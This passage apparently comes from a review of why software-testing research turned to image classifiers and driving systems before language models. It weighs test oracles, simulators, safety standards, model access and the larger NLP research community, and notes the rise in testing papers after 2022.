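If the lack of an oracle for open-ended answers had deterred software testers, they would probably have tested language tasks with fixed labels, such as sentiment classification, before open-ended ones.

Translation was the first language task to attract a steady series of software testing papers. It attracted testers partly because it lacked a test oracle, a problem they could already address with metamorphic testing.

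The explanation works better for coverage research, in which a typical experiment counts how many failures each method finds. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* notes that a pass or a failure is harder to define for generative models, so researchers use measures such as BLEU or perplexity (how badly a model predicts a text). These scores vary continuously, so someone still has to decide how bad a score must be to count as a failure. Testing an image classifier on labelled images doesn't require that decision. This gives coverage researchers a reason to avoid open-ended tasks, but not sentiment classification, where the labels are just as simple.

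### Cars, safety standards and simulators

A driving error can kill someone, and the car industry has money to spend on preventing such errors. If this explains the gap, we would expect much of the research on testing image systems to be about driving and to match what car developers need.

Most of the image research doesn't involve driving. In Giray's review, studies of image classification far outnumbered studies of driving, and only nine of the coverage papers up to 2025 used Udacity's driving images. Cars still provide much of the motivation. For example, Mzoughi and colleagues mention a fatal Tesla crash but test their generators on digits and photographs. Concern about cars may have made research on image classifiers seem more urgent, but it can't directly explain experiments on handwritten digits.

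Early research on testing driving systems didn't closely match industry practice either. Lou and colleagues interviewed developers from ten autonomous driving companies and surveyed 100 people who had worked on driving systems. All ten interviewees worked on systems with separate modules for tasks such as detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a route, whereas DeepTest had tested single networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. The developers wanted help with finding unexpected situations, building complex traffic scenarios, speeding up tests and labelling data. Lou and colleagues overstate the gap when they say existing methods considered only simple changes to images, since they also describe a tool that recreates reported crashes in a simulator. Still, the mismatch suggests that researchers were often testing the networks they could download.

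The survey by Lou and colleagues is modest evidence about industry because they sent out 1,978 questionnaires and received only 100 completed ones, 54% of them from people at research institutes. Researchers have kept up contact with practitioners, however. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) also combines a practitioner survey with a literature review.

Two international standards could also have encouraged research on driving. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough, as in the 2016 Tesla crash. Their dates don't match the start of the research in 2017. ISO 26262 first appeared in 2011, and ISO 21448 became a full standard only in 2022, after a preliminary version in 2019. The standards may have helped sustain the work, but the evidence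 is circumstantial.

Simulators are a more convincing part of the explanation. Developers widely use programs such as Carla to place a virtual car in traffic and repeat a scene as often as they like. A simulator can also act as a partial oracle, because a program can detect a collision without a human judge. Language testers had little comparable until agents began to book flights or change settings, which gave testers an end result to check. However, a car may behave differently on a real road than in a simulator, and *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reviews that difference.

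The car industry now has a reason to test language systems as well as image systems. The in-car assistants that Sorokin and colleagues tested with BMW are language systems, and they can make mistakes that a carmaker wants to find before its customers do.

### Hidden internals

Testers of commercial language models can see the text a model produces but not its neuron outputs. This restriction should reduce white-box research on language but not affect black-box research, and it should matter less for models whose weights are public.

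The kinds of tests researchers have published fit this prediction. Ren and colleagues observe that most methods for testing transformers are black-box, and they had to limit their own study to open models. The transformers' size adds to the problem, although even image networks can be slow to measure. One version of k-multisection coverage needed over 100 hours on VGG16 when Li and colleagues tried to rank images with it.

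Lack of access to model internals can't explain the overall shortage of papers before 2022, because BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 were all open and a tester could examine every neuron. The number of papers later grew even though much of the new work concerns commercial models that testers could reach only through prompts. Lack of access affected the kind of testing researchers did much more than the amount.

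### The work was happening elsewhere

NLP researchers were also testing language systems, using methods such as CheckList. If they had already covered the subject, reviews limited to software engineering would miss most of the work, and software testers would have had less reason to study it.

Reviews did miss a good deal of relevant work. Just after their remark about the gap, Borg and colleagues describe several NLP papers on judging generated language, including one that compares 23 measures of dialogue quality on ten datasets. Giray attributes the rift between machine learning and software engineering partly to different interests, with machine learning researchers concentrating on algorithms and their performance, and software engineers on building and deploying whole systems. Giray also describes a review of large machine learning systems in which only about five of the 72 papers came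 from software engineering venues.

The NLP community has also remained far larger in this area. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) covers 77 conferences and reports that AI conferences published about ten times as many papers on large language models as conferences in other fields. By 2024, such papers made up more than 60% of the total at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. Many of them aren't about testing, but even a small fraction could outnumber the papers from software engineering.

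This explains why the shortage looked worse from inside software engineering than it was. It doesn't explain why software testers preferred images, because images also had a large research community. Machine learning researchers had been publishing adversarial images for years before DeepXplore, and software testers entered that field anyway. There is no obvious reason why an existing research community would deter them from language but not from images.

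### The years after 2022 as a test

The number of papers rose after 2022, which suggests that software testers were responding to demand and that difficulty had not been the main obstacle. Sentences were still discrete and open-ended answers were still hard to judge, but the use of language models had grown enormously. The rise was clearest for agents, which are harder to test than a sentiment classifier because they take many steps and can fail at any of them.

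Testing language systems may also have become easier. Language models can paraphrase a sentence or judge whether two answers agree, which once required a person or a special program. This made tests easier to write, but LLMorph's false alarm rate was still within the range of earlier studies. Researchers published more even though false alarms remained one of the main difficulties.

Access also became easier, since testers no longer have to train a separate network for each language task. Because each experiment took less work, the number of papers could have grown without any increase in demand.

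Machine translation is a problem for both accounts. Google Translate was already free and very popular, yet by the end of 2020 software testers had published only a few papers on it. A large user base and an easy interface weren't enough to attract many testers.

Another possibility is that software engineers became familiar with language models through their own work. Translation systems never had this role in software engineering. Between the two periods that Saghi and colleagues compared, code generation rose from 3.9% to 12.9% of AI papers. By 2025, 43.4% of research papers at the three conferences involved a large language model. Someone who has spent a year getting a model to write code already has the software and experience to test one, and has probably seen it make mistakes.

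This would explain why the rise came after 2022 and why general methods for testing neural networks still rely on digits and photographs, since researchers could continue that work without using language models. But the only evidence is that the timing matches, and familiarity grew alongside public use, so the figures can't be used to separate their effects. Publication records could provide a better test. If familiarity mattered, many of the people who began testing language models after 2022 should have published on code generation first, and fewer should have come from image testing.
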